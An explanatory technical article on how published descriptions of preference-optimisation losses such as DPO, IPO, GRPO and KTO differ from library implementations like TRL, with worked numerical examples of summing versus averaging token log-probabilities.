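# Differences between the published description of a preference-optimisation algorithm and the code that implements it, and how to test which one explains a model's behaviour

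## What the paper specifies, what the code decides, and what counts as a discrepancy

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements about which of several responses is better. It usually follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The best-known methods are direct preference optimisation (DPO), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with the PPO algorithm, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

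Each method has a published paper, with an objective, a derivation and some experiments, and software that turns text into changes in a model's weights. People who did not write the paper often wrote the software or rewrote it later. The paper and the software sometimes differ, and anyone explaining a trained model's behaviour then has to decide which to consult. It helps to know first how much the papers specify.

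### The objective and the DPO loss

DPO trains on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt x, a response y_w that a labeller preferred, and a response y_l that the labeller rejected. The model being trained is called the policy, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the preceding tokens.

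Suppose a reward function r(x,y) scores responses. A policy that chases the score alone can drift towards odd text on which the score is unreliable. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from this objective:

```
maximise over π:   E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )
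```

E is the average over prompts from a dataset and responses sampled from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from π. For a single response, that difference is called the log-ratio. The positive coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises π for diverging from π_ref.

The problem has an exact solution, and Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, works through the algebra line by line. Substituting the definition of KL and dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β. Now let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over every possible response. Dividing by Z(x) makes that product a proper probability distribution, and the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between π and this distribution, minus log Z(x), which the policy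 cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. The optimal policy is therefore:

```
π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)
```

So the best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward. If one response scores 0.1 higher than another, the reweighting multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 2.7 when β = 0.1, but only by about 1.2 when β = 0.5.

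Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over all possible texts. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving the equation for the reward, which comes out as β times the log-ratio of the optimal policy, plus β·log Z(x). They then bring in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about choices: a labeller prefers y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1+e^−u). Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt matters here, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the trainable policy where the optimal one stood, and fitting it by maximum likelihood, gives the DPO loss:

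```
L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β · ( log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)]
                       − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ) ]
```

E is now an average over pairs in a fixed dataset, and training needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. The gradient pushes log π(y_w|x) up and log π(y_l|x) down, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. But the loss decreases as the gap between the two widens, even if both fall. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities do tend to fall, with the rejected response's falling faster.

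The link to the optimal policy is specific to this loss and relies on using the probability of the whole response and one reference model throughout. A programmer who changes either may still get a good model, but can no longer use the algebra to explain why it is good.

### PPO and GRPO, which sample during training

PPO-based RLHF aims at the same objective in more stages. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes the pipeline. A model is fine-tuned on demonstrations and a reward model is fitted to preference pairs. The policy then generates its own responses, called rollouts, and is trained on the scores they receive. The score arrives at the end of a rollout, while a KL penalty of β times the log-ratio applies at every token. A value model predicts the reward still to come, and the advantage A measures how much better the rollout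 did than that baseline. The code may take several update steps on one batch of rollouts, so PPO also tracks the importance ratio ρ, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Each token contributes min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A), which removes any further gain once ρ rises above 1+ε when A is positive, or falls below 1−ε when A is negative. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.2. They also trained DPO models and ordinary reward models on the same pairs in the same order. The reward implicit in DPO predicted held-out preferences less accurately at three model sizes and across four random seeds, which suggests that methods with the same theoretical optimum can still produce different results in practice.

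*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which needs fewer resources than PPO, mainly because it drops the value model. The policy samples a group of responses to each question (64 in the paper's run), and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the basic version, every token in a response gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. The loss also divides each response's total over tokens by the response's length, which critics have since linked to a length bias.

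Since then, the name "GRPO" has come to cover variants of the original algorithm. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives a GRPO objective with no KL penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) also drops the penalty, following a later variant called DAPO, and adopts DAPO's "Clip-Higher" rule, which sets the upper clipping bound further from 1 than the lower one. Yet the formula in *AgentMath* still clips symmetrically, at 1−ε and 1+ε. The paper therefore supports two different implementations, one that follows the formula and one that follows the sentence below it.

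### One preference pair, from text to weight update

DPO has the simplest loss of these methods, so it is a good example of how much a loss leaves unspecified. *DPO Trainer*, the DPO documentation in Hugging Face's widely used TRL library, has a toy example in which the prompt asks what colour the sky is, the chosen response is "It is blue." and the rejected one is "It is green."

The equation takes x and y as given, whereas the software starts with text. For conversational data, TRL first applies the model's chat template, which wraps each message in markers showing who is speaking, and a tokenizer then splits the result into tokens. This stage involves many small choices. In their summarisation work, Huang and colleagues put a space before every response and none after the "TL;DR:" that closes the prompt, and they shorten an overlong post by removing its last paragraph so that it doesn't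 stop mid-sentence. TRL instead keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of any sequence by default, so a long response can lose its ending.

Next the code needs a mask, which marks the tokens to include in the calculation. The equation mostly determines which tokens these are, because π(y|x) is the probability of the response given the prompt, so prompt tokens are left out. In a copy of DPO code that Tony363 (2023) posted online, the label −100 marks tokens to ignore. Forgetting to mask the prompt would not change the DPO loss as written if the code sums over tokens rather than averaging, because the same prompt terms appear for both responses and cancel in the subtraction. The equation doesn't specify whether y includes the token that ends a response. Huang and colleagues warn against the common practice of using one token both to end a text and to pad short texts to equal length. During supervised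 fine-tuning the mask then hides the ending along with the padding, and the model often fails to learn to stop.

The policy now reads both sequences, and the code looks up the log-probability of each response token. Since π(y|x) is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and Lambert states that DPO uses the sum. The short PyTorch function in the appendix of the DPO paper does not enforce this, because it takes one precomputed number per response, which could equally be a per-token mean. The code that Tony363 posted has a switch between the two and sums by default. The function also takes the reference model's log-probabilities as input, so the choice of reference model is specified only in the paper's prose, which recommends the SFT model that generated the data or, failing that, a model fine-tuned on the preferred responses. Neither the equation nor the function deals with dropout, the random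 switching-off of units during training, which would give the same response a different log-probability on every pass. TRL turns dropout off by default.

The loss function in the code gives the same result as the equation, although it subtracts in a different order. It computes the chosen log-probability minus the rejected one under the policy, does the same under the reference model, and subtracts the second difference from the first. The variable names can be confusing, since `pi_logratios` in the code compares two responses under one model, while a log-ratio in the equation compares two models on one response. When training starts from the reference model, every log-ratio in the equation is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. Suppose the policy later raises the log-probability of "It is blue." by 2 and lowers that of "It is green." by 3, relative to the reference. With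 β = 0.1, the argument of σ is then 0.5 and the loss is about 0.474.

The paper is less consistent about the gradient. The derivation in its appendix starts from a loss with the winner and loser swapped, and it ends with a weight that is largest for pairs the policy already ranks correctly. In the main text, the weight is largest for pairs the policy ranks incorrectly, and Lambert's derivation agrees. The error has probably harmed no training run, because programmers normally write only the loss and let software compute the gradient. But an auditor who checked a hand-written gradient against the appendix would reject correct code.

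The equation averages the loss over pairs, while the appendix function returns one loss per pair, so the calling code has to do the averaging. Rafailov and colleagues give the training settings in prose. They use RMSprop with batches of 64 and a learning rate that rises to 1e-6 over 150 steps, and they set β to 0.1, or 0.5 for summarisation. TRL's defaults have the same learning rate and usual β, but use AdamW, no warm-up and a batch size of 8 per device.

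| Step | DPO equation | Appendix function |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | leaves open | leaves open |
| Tokenising and truncation | leaves open | leaves open |
| Mask | excludes the prompt; leaves the end token open | leaves open |
| Log-probability of a response | fixes a sum over tokens | takes it as input |
| Reference model | includes one; the prose identifies it | takes its log-probabilities as input |
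| Loss for one pair | fixes | fixes |
| Averaging over pairs | fixes a mean | leaves to the caller |
| Optimiser step | leaves open | leaves open; the prose lists settings |

The function specifies only one of the eight steps, and the paper presents it only as code for the loss. A reader therefore learns little about a training run from the statement "we used the official DPO loss". Some developers also fill the gaps by drawing on existing code rather than working only from the paper. PyTorch, for example, says in the source code of its torchtune library that the DPO loss is based on TRL's implementation at a particular commit (a saved version of the code). Both mistakes and choices that the paper left open can pass from library to library this way.

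### What counts as a discrepancy

With so much left open, most code will contain things that the paper lacks, and calling all of them discrepancies would make the word useless. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, define a paper-code discrepancy more strictly, as a conflict of meaning between the method a publication describes and the method the code carries out. The conflict must alter the scientific logic, the experimental protocol or the mathematics. They collected 92 real discrepancies from GitHub issues and published reproduction attempts to test whether language models could find them, and the best model found under half. They suggest that discrepancies arise because one person writes the paper and another the code, a writer simplifies for readability, or the code changes and nobody updates the manuscript.

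Their definition has three types. In a **difference**, the code does something other than what the paper describes. For example, some code for the IPO loss, a relative of DPO, averages log-probabilities over tokens where the paper sums them. A smaller case is harder to classify. Huang and colleagues were reproducing a 2020 summarisation paper from OpenAI by Stiennon and colleagues, which draws the initial weights of the reward model's output layer from N(0, 1/(d+1)), where d is the width of the model. The code uses N(0, 1/√(d+1)), and Huang and colleagues call the paper's version a minor typo. If the second number is a standard deviation in both places, the two differ by a factor of about 45 for a model 2,048 units wide. But papers often put the variance there, and if this one does, its formula implies a standard deviation of 1/√(d+1), which matches the code.

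A **paper omission** is an important component that appears in the code but not in the text. Reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation before PPO uses them, is a likely example. Huang and colleagues trace it to a line of code in an earlier OpenAI project rather than to a passage in the project's paper, which suggests that they found no description of it there.

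In a **code omission**, the paper describes a step that the code lacks. DAPO includes "dynamic sampling", which discards questions whose sampled answers all receive the same score. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a list of settings for reproducing published methods in TRL, marks this component as unsupported but gives a configuration "to reproduce the paper's setting" without it. TRL is not DAPO's original code, but Baumgärtner and Gurevych sensibly count reimplementations too, because researchers build on them.

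In their real examples 55% are differences, and about a quarter concern the loss. They leave several kinds of mismatch out:

- A bug is a fault that has nothing to do with the paper's description. The shared end-and-padding token is one, on the assumption that the programmer meant to hide only the padding.
- A changed default does not count if the user can still select the paper's value. TRL's AdamW is a case of this, since one setting swaps the optimiser.
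- Trivial details, such as a small constant that prevents division by zero, do not count either.

An unspecified detail differs from a discrepancy because the paper contains no statement that the code could contradict. For example, Stiennon and colleagues trained for a million episodes, but their dataset held only 116,722 prompts. Huang and colleagues infer that the original run reshuffled and reused the data, but they call this an educated guess.

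These boundaries suit a benchmark, where two annotators need to reach the same verdict. They are less suited to explaining a model's behaviour, because bugs and changed defaults also alter the weights. For example, the documentation for an older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* gives "keep_end" as the truncation setting, but the current default is "keep_start". The same script could therefore train on different text from an overlong example before and after that change. Even the trivial constant can matter in GRPO. If every response in a group earns the same reward, the advantage in *DeepSeekMath*'s formula is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. *AgentMath* adds a constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero.

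An audit of a trained model therefore has to cover bugs and defaults as well as discrepancies, but it should label them separately because they call for different remedies. A bug needs a repair, a default needs a line in the configuration file, and a discrepancy may require a correction to the paper.

### What it means to govern

A model's weights depend on the version of the code that was run, its settings, the data and the versions of the underlying libraries, even if the paper describes something different. The public repository is only indirect evidence of how the model was trained, since its current version may not be the one that ran. Library versions matter in small ways that are easy to miss. For example, when a user gives TRL a model's name and no numerical precision, TRL loads the weights as 32-bit numbers, whereas the underlying Transformers library, since its version 5, takes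 the precision from the model's own configuration.

The paper defines the claims about the method. It explains why the loss should lead to a good policy and describes the procedure that supposedly produced the reported scores. If the code computed something else, the scores still measure the result of running that code, but they are not evidence for the method in the paper's equation.

Secondary documents can misstate what a paper specifies and supply different settings. *DeepSeekMath*, the GRPO paper, lists several hyperparameters, including a KL coefficient of 0.04 and 64 samples per question. Hugging Face's entry for the paper says that it does not specify its hyperparameters, and substitutes those of a later model, DeepSeek-R1, which used 0.001 and 16. A user who followed that entry would use a KL coefficient forty times smaller than the paper's, and might well report having used GRPO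 as published.

Sometimes people notice a model's behaviour first and then look to the code for an explanation. Huang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's original summarisation model always finished its summaries in under 48 tokens. They suspect this is because the training code samples exactly 48 tokens, discards whatever follows the end token, and gives a fixed score of −1 to any summary that lacks an end token. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the original model without the rule.

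The size of a difference between paper and code is a poor guide to whether it changes what the model does, which is what matters in practice. Huang and colleagues measured the effects of two differences that look equally minor. Padding the inputs on the left, when reward-model training had padded them on the right, changed the average score from their largest reward model by about 0.0005. Reward whitening, which takes a few lines of code to rescale the rewards, made the trained models write noticeably shorter summaries, which the judge preferred less often.

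## How response log-probabilities are summed or averaged in DPO, IPO and related losses

Like the function in the DPO paper, the four-line version of the loss in Lambert's *Lecture 6* takes finished log-probabilities as input. Some other function has already combined the tokens, and it can do so in two ways:

```
sum:    Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)             = log π(y|x)
mean:   (1/|y|) · Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)   = log π(y|x) / |y|
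```

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is everything before it in the response, and |y| is the number of tokens counted. Whether the log-probabilities are summed or averaged matters little in supervised fine-tuning, because the loss is proportional to the log-probability and dividing by length only changes the weight of each example. DPO puts the log-probability inside log σ and IPO puts it inside a square, so dividing by length also changes the point at which the loss stops widening the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses.

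Suppose the chosen response in a preference pair has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Relative to the reference model, the policy has raised the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.02 and lowered that of each rejected token by 0.01. Let h be the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. Summing over tokens gives log-ratios of 4 and −1, so h = 5. Averaging gives 0.02 and −0.01, so h = 0.03. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss is about 0.474 with sums and about 0.692 with means, which is barely below the 0.693 at which training starts.

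Averaging instead of summing changes how the update is distributed across tokens, as well as its size. Summing gives every token in the pair the same weight, so the longer response has more total weight. Averaging gives the two responses the same total weight, so each token of a 100-token response has twice the weight of each token of a 200-token response.

### Which tokens the mask counts

The mask determines which tokens enter the sum. For a mean, it also sets the divisor, so some masking mistakes that leave the sum unchanged still change the mean.

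An older version of Hugging Face's TRL joined the chosen and rejected responses of a batch into one block, so that the model needed only one pass, and padded each response to the length of the longest. If a programmer set the log-probabilities of the padding to zero but still counted those positions, the sum would stay the same, but the mean would divide the rejected response's −1 by 200 instead of 100, and h would drop from 0.03 to 0.025. Since the longest response in the batch sets the padded length, the loss on one pair would also depend on which other pairs were in its batch.

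An unmasked prompt, harmless in a summed DPO loss, also distorts a mean. If a 100-token prompt is left unmasked, the two means become 4/300 and −1/200, and h falls to about 0.018, even if the policy's probabilities for the prompt haven't changed.

The end-of-sequence token barely changes the token count used to average log-probabilities, but it gives the model its only direct signal about when to stop. When a tokenizer has no padding token, Hugging Face uses the end-of-sequence token for padding as well, which Huang and colleagues warn against. A mask that identifies padding by token ID would then also remove the real end-of-sequence token, while a mask built from recorded lengths would keep it.

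Truncation can remove the ending from only one response in a pair. If the chosen response exceeds the length limit and the rejected one doesn't, training lowers the probability of stopping where the rejected response stopped, but it can't raise the probability of the chosen response's ending, which has been cut off. Enough pairs like this could plausibly teach a model to ramble, even if the labellers didn't care about length.

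### How TRL changed its IPO loss

IPO, or identity preference optimisation, comes from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, a paper by researchers at DeepMind. Their objection to DPO is that β can stop working as a restraint. If labellers prefer y_w to y_l every single time, the Bradley–Terry model can explain this only with an infinite difference in reward, and the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, whatever the value of β. IPO gives h a finite target:

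```
L_IPO = E[ ( h − 1/(2β) )² ]
```

With β = 0.1, the target is 5. If h exceeds 5, the loss rises again and the update reduces h.

Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) describes the paper's demonstration, in which a policy chooses among three actions with a fixed order of preference. DPO pushed the probability of the best action almost to 1 and gave the same curves at every strength of regularisation. IPO's curves changed with the strength of regularisation, as they should.

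The actions in that demonstration have no tokens, but the paper treats a language model as a bandit policy, which picks a whole response in a single step. Read literally, its loss therefore uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is the sum of the token log-probabilities. For the example pair, summing gives h = 5 and a loss of 0, while averaging gives a loss of (0.03 − 5)², or about 24.7. The first version of the code would make no update for this pair, and the second would give it nearly the same loss as before training.

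TRL has both summed and averaged token log-probabilities for IPO. The documentation for version 0.7.4 lists only the standard DPO loss and a hinge loss. Hugging Face added IPO in version 0.7.5, under the changelog title *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss*, and at first summed the tokens as in DPO. In the release notes for version 0.7.11, *DPO important fixes*, the developers wrote that they had "fixed issues with respect to IPO loss" and that results were now consistent, but they didn't explain what had been wrong. In the documentation that followed, Hugging Face wrote that IPO averages over the log-likelihoods of the completion "as per the paper", whereas DPO only sums them. The change reportedly came after contact with the paper's authors.

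A model trained with the "ipo" option in versions 0.7.5 to 0.7.10 was probably trained on summed log-probabilities, and one trained with the versions soon after on averaged ones. Hugging Face now documents the option in one sentence about the identity transform and no longer mentions averaging.

Whether this was a bug fix depends on how one defines the method. If the authors did ask for averaging, the new code is closer to what they intended. But it is further from what they published, so averaged IPO remains a difference in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's sense.

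#### What averaging does to β

The fix changed the meaning of β far more than the release notes suggest. Suppose both responses have L tokens. The averaged loss then rearranges into a summed one:

```
( h_sum/L − 1/(2β) )²  =  (1/L²) · ( h_sum − L/(2β) )²
```

Averaging at a given β is therefore the same as summing at β/L, apart from a constant factor. For 100-token responses and β = 0.1, averaging raises the target for the summed gap from 5 to 500.

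A policy probably could not reach the averaged target, a gap of 5 per token, without degenerating. If the reference model gives the chosen tokens an average log-probability of −1, the policy can gain at most 1 per token on them, because no probability can exceed 1. The rest would have to come from making each rejected token about e⁴, or 55, times less likely. In practice h stays far below the target, so the gradient of the loss with respect to h is nearly constant. IPO was designed to give the gap a finite target, but at this β the target has very little effect.

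This matters for the best-known comparison of IPO with other methods. *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms* contains the scripts Hugging Face used to train two models, a Zephyr model on the UltraFeedback dataset and OpenHermes-2.5 on OpenOrca data. The scripts train each model with DPO, IPO and KTO (a method that learns from separate judgements of good and bad responses) at a fixed learning rate. They use ten values of β (0.01, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1), which makes 60 runs.

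For a summed IPO loss, those β values set targets for the summed gap h between about 0.56 and 50. For an averaged loss on 100-token responses, they set targets for the summed gap between about 56 and 5,000, so the two ranges don't overlap. If IPO's scores improved after the fix, either averaging itself or the much weaker restraint from the larger targets might have helped. A summed loss with a much smaller β would have been the natural control.

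Argilla reports results on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions whose answers are graded by a language model. IPO did well on Zephyr, but the advantage did not carry over to OpenHermes. Argilla gives only one set of results and doesn't specify whether the code behind them summed or averaged the log-probabilities, so we can't tell from these scores what the fix did. Argilla also told readers in March 2024 to install TRL's development version for IPO "due to a discrepancy", so the problem was known outside Hugging Face.

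Even a full set of scores from before and after might not isolate the effect of one change, because *DPO important fixes* also lists a correction to padding in the DPO trainer and another for Mistral models used with FlashAttention 2, a faster way of computing attention. Both models in the comparison descend from Mistral 7B, so anyone who reran the scripts on the new version may have changed three things at once.

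The scripts name each saved model after its loss and β, for instance "ipo-0.1". The name doesn't show whether the loss sums or averages log-probabilities, although the two versions' targets for a pair of 100-token responses differ by a factor of 100.

### Copies of the loss function

Other developers had copied TRL's loss function by then, but the copies don't show whether their IPO sums or averages log-probabilities. Clay-Atlas (2024), a personal blog, reproduced the function on 2 January 2024 with "ipo" among its options. Cerebras, which makes AI hardware, based the DPO loss in its own library on the same TRL file. The Cerebras function subtracts 1/(2β) from h and squares the result, as in the formula above. It doesn't divide by length, but the code that calls it may do so before passing in the log-probabilities, so this isn't evidence of summing. The comments in the Cerebras code recommend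 a β between 0.1 and 0.5, which gives a target gap of 1 to 5 over the whole response if the caller sums, or per token if it averages.

Version 0.2 of PyTorch's torchtune library offered "ipo" as a loss, but the later file contains only the DPO loss and a hinge loss, so the question of whether IPO sums or averages log-probabilities no longer arises there. Both versions credit a specific TRL commit, which identifies the copied function precisely. To check for averaging, however, a reader has to find the function in that commit that adds up the token log-probabilities, then confirm that torchtune's version matches.

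Logged metrics can also be misleading. In the function that Clay-Atlas copied, the reward reported for a chosen response is β times its log-ratio. For the example pair, this reward is 0.4 with sums and 0.002 with means, so the reward curves of an averaged IPO run and a DPO run are on different scales. Hugging Face describes one of TRL's current metrics as the average log-probability of the tokens in the chosen completion. This could be a mean per token or a sum per response that the code then averages over the batch.

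### Methods that average by design

In some methods averaging is part of the published loss, and there it is the code that sums that departs from the paper. Length-normalised DPO is the closest to the original. It divides each log-ratio by the length of its response:

```
L = −E[ log σ( β · ( (1/|y_w|)·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)]
                   − (1/|y_l|)·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ) ]
```

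The developers of Tülu 3, a family of openly documented language models, trained with this loss. A user had asked for length normalisation in TRL, but the issue was closed without a fix. In March 2026, BrownianNotion (2026) proposed code for it in *Add length-normalized sigmoid loss type to DPO trainer*. Until then, someone who tried to reproduce Tülu 3 with TRL's ordinary DPO option would have trained on summed log-probabilities.

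The proposed code divides each response's score by the number of completion tokens in its mask, or by 1 if the mask is empty, which avoids dividing zero by zero when truncation has removed the entire response. If truncation has removed both responses in a pair, h is 0 and the pair contributes a constant loss with no gradient.

Finding the right paper for the length-normalised DPO loss takes some effort. BrownianNotion took the formula from Tülu 3, which cites SimPO, and noted that SimPO's main loss is different. Hugging Face's DPO documentation credits only the SimPO authors. Its paper index is more exact, stating that the SimPO paper tested length-normalised DPO in an appendix and that Tülu 3 later adopted it. An auditor who followed the shorter credit to SimPO's main equation would find no reference model in it and might conclude that the code was wrong.

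The same index gives a configuration for Tülu 3's loss that sets only the loss type, so β stays at TRL's default of 0.1, which suits summed log-probabilities. For the example pair, a length-normalised loss would need a β of about 17 to give σ the same input as ordinary DPO at 0.1. With β left at 0.1, σ stays close to one half, so pairs that the policy already ranks well keep almost as much weight as pairs it ranks badly. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale small gradients, so the model would still train, but with hardly any of the slowing down that DPO's sigmoid normally provides.

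#### Is averaging sound?

DPO's derivation relies on the probability of the whole response, so dividing by length seems to break it. There is a way to repair the algebra. Define a new policy that gives each response its original probability raised to the power 1/|y|:

```
π̃(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|) / Z̃(x)
```

Z̃(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Repeating the DPO derivation with π̃ and the matching π̃_ref in place of π and π_ref gives exactly length-normalised DPO, because the normalising terms depend only on the prompt and cancel in the subtraction. Averaging therefore solves the same kind of problem as DPO, with the KL penalty measured between the transformed policies.

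However, the model writes text by sampling from π, and π̃ can be a very different distribution. If a vocabulary has ten tokens, all equally likely under π at every step, then every string has a weight of 0.1 under π̃ before normalisation, whatever its length. But there are 100 strings of two tokens and ten billion strings of ten tokens, so almost all of π̃'s probability lies on the longest strings allowed. We can therefore infer little about the fairly short answers that people see from a guarantee about π̃. Averaging may still work better in practice, but the argument for it has to come from experiments, as does the argument for averaged IPO.

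#### SimPO and ORPO

SimPO drops the reference model and compares the mean log-probabilities directly:

```
L_SimPO = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|)·log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|)·log π(y_l|x) − γ ) ]
```

The margin γ is the amount by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. According to the abstract in Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer*, SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard, without making responses much longer. These gains can't be attributed to averaging alone, because SimPO also removes the reference model and adds the margin.

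Averaging matters more in SimPO than in DPO. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so both responses start with a log-ratio of zero, whatever their length. Without that subtraction, as in SimPO, a 200-token response averaging −1 per token has a summed score of −200, while a 100-token response has −100 even though its average is the same. Replacing the mean with a sum in SimPO would therefore make the loss depend mostly on which response is longer.

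ORPO also uses no reference model. It adds a term to an ordinary supervised loss that compares the odds of the two responses, P/(1 − P), where P is the exponential of a response's mean log-probability per token. If that mean is −1, P is about 0.37 and the odds are about 0.58. If code used the sum instead, P for a 200-token response with the same mean would be e⁻²⁰⁰. The denominator would then be almost exactly 1, so the odds ratio would be practically the same as a ratio of probabilities.

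#### Between a sum and a mean

Some losses, such as LD-DPO, fall between summing and averaging. LD-DPO counts the longer response's tokens in full up to the length of the shorter response, and multiplies the contribution of the rest by a factor α. According to Hugging Face's summary of the LD-DPO paper, the reason is that standard DPO is sensitive to length and often pushes models towards verbosity. The paper suggests α = 0.5 as a starting point. With that value, the first 100 chosen tokens in the example pair contribute 2 and the other 100 contribute 1, so h is 4.

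WPO keeps DPO's loss, which sums log-probabilities over tokens, but multiplies each pair's loss by a weight computed from average log-probabilities per token under the current policy. Finding a division by length in WPO code therefore does not show that the loss itself uses averages.

| Loss, at β = 0.1 | h for the example pair | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5 | 0.474 |
| LD-DPO, α = 0.5 | 4 | 0.513 |
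| Length-normalised DPO | 0.03 | 0.692 |
| IPO, summed | 5 | 0 |
| IPO, averaged | 0.03 | 24.7 |

### Supervised terms added to DPO

DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one, so several methods add a supervised loss, the negative log-probability of the chosen response. A model trained this way may well appear in a results table as "DPO", but the closed-form solution in the DPO paper no longer describes the optimum of its training loss.

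Two such methods share the initials RPO. Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization gives the supervised term a weight of 1, while Regularized Preference Optimization uses 0.005. Older versions of Hugging Face's TRL had a setting called `rpo_alpha` for the first method. Users of current versions list the losses and their weights instead, so the same experiment looks different in old and new configuration files.

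The weights are hard to interpret without knowing whether the supervised term is a sum or a mean over tokens. At the start of training, the DPO loss has a gradient of magnitude β/2 with respect to the log-probability of each token in the 200-token chosen response.

| Method | DPO's push per token | Supervised push, if a sum | Supervised push, if a mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1, β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.005 |
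| Weight 0.005, β = 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000025 |

In the first row, the supervised term is twenty times stronger than the DPO term if it is summed over the response's tokens and ten times weaker if it is averaged. In the second row, which uses the β that Hugging Face lists for Regularized Preference Optimization, it is as strong as the DPO term if summed and 200 times weaker if averaged. Hugging Face describes the term in TRL only as the negative log-likelihood loss, which fits either a sum or an average. The term could also be averaged over all the tokens in a batch, and the same choice arises in PPO and GRPO.

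Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization also requires a step outside the loss function. After each round, the current model writes new reasoning and answers, which become the next round's preference pairs. Hugging Face warns that TRL doesn't automate this loop, so a user who runs the listed configuration once applies the method's loss but doesn't train on pairs generated by the updated model.

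Another way to counter falling probabilities is the "dpop" option in the Cerebras library, which subtracts a penalty from h whenever the policy gives the chosen response a lower log-probability than the reference model does. By default, the penalty is 5 times the difference. If the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 2 and the rejected one's by 5, plain DPO has h = 3 and a loss of about 0.55 at β = 0.1, which counts as a success. The penalty lowers h to −7 and raises the loss to about 1.10, so the same pair counts as a failure under "dpop".

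Mixed Preference Optimization combines three losses: DPO with a weight of 0.8, BCO with 0.2, and a supervised term with 1. BCO trains a classifier to label chosen responses 1 and rejected responses 0, so its loss should score each response separately. However, the formula for BCO on pairs in Hugging Face's documentation is identical to the DPO loss. If TRL's code followed that formula, the first two losses would add up to DPO with a weight of 1. The error is probably in the documentation rather than the code, but confirming this requires reading the code.

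### Simplified versions of SPPO, EXO and KTO

Libraries sometimes replace a quantity in a method with one that is easier to obtain. SPPO (self-play preference optimisation) uses the probability P that a response would beat the policy's own responses, and trains β times the response's log-ratio towards P − 1/2. Hugging Face states that TRL's version approximates this with hard labels, setting P to 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. An ordinary preference dataset records only which response won, so the code probably has nothing else to use.

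The hard-label approximation still changes the target considerably. With the β of 0.001 that Hugging Face lists for SPPO, a winner with P = 0.6 should have a log-ratio of 100, but the hard label raises that target to 500. If the reference model gives a 200-token response a log-probability of −1 per token, the total is −200, so the log-ratio can never exceed 200. The soft target is therefore possible to reach, whereas the hard one keeps pushing the log-ratio upwards. Hard labels also treat narrow and decisive wins alike, although SPPO's loss is designed largely to distinguish them.

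TRL also leaves out part of EXO, which reverses the direction of the KL divergence that DPO implicitly minimises. The full method compares more than two responses sampled from the SFT model, but TRL implements the version for pairs. In the current documentation, Hugging Face requires a label-smoothing value above zero for this loss, which treats each label as slightly uncertain, and recommends 0.001. The configuration it gives for reproducing the EXO paper doesn't set this value. The default was 0 in the older documentation, and if it still is, the configuration doesn't meet the library's requirement.

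KTO scores a response by how far its log-ratio lies above or below a baseline that approximates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. This approximation is part of the method, because measuring the divergence properly would require new samples from the policy at every step. KTO instead pairs prompts with responses from other examples in the batch, averages their log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero, since a KL divergence can't be negative.

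Estimating the baseline from the batch makes the loss on each response depend on the other responses in that batch. Suppose a good response has a log-ratio of 4 and β is 0.1. Its score after the sigmoid is about 0.60 with a baseline of 0, and about 0.52 with a baseline of 3. Small batches make the baseline noisier, so batch size matters more here than in DPO. Changing how the code computes the baseline from the batch changes the loss, even if the rest of the formula stays the same.

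TRL first offered KTO inside the DPO trainer, as an option for preference pairs called "kto_pair", and now has a separate KTO trainer. The scripts in *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms* use "kto_pair", so the KTO scores in that comparison come from paired data. KTO's main attraction, however, is that it can learn from single responses marked as good or bad.

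## Which reference model is used, and how the KL penalty is computed

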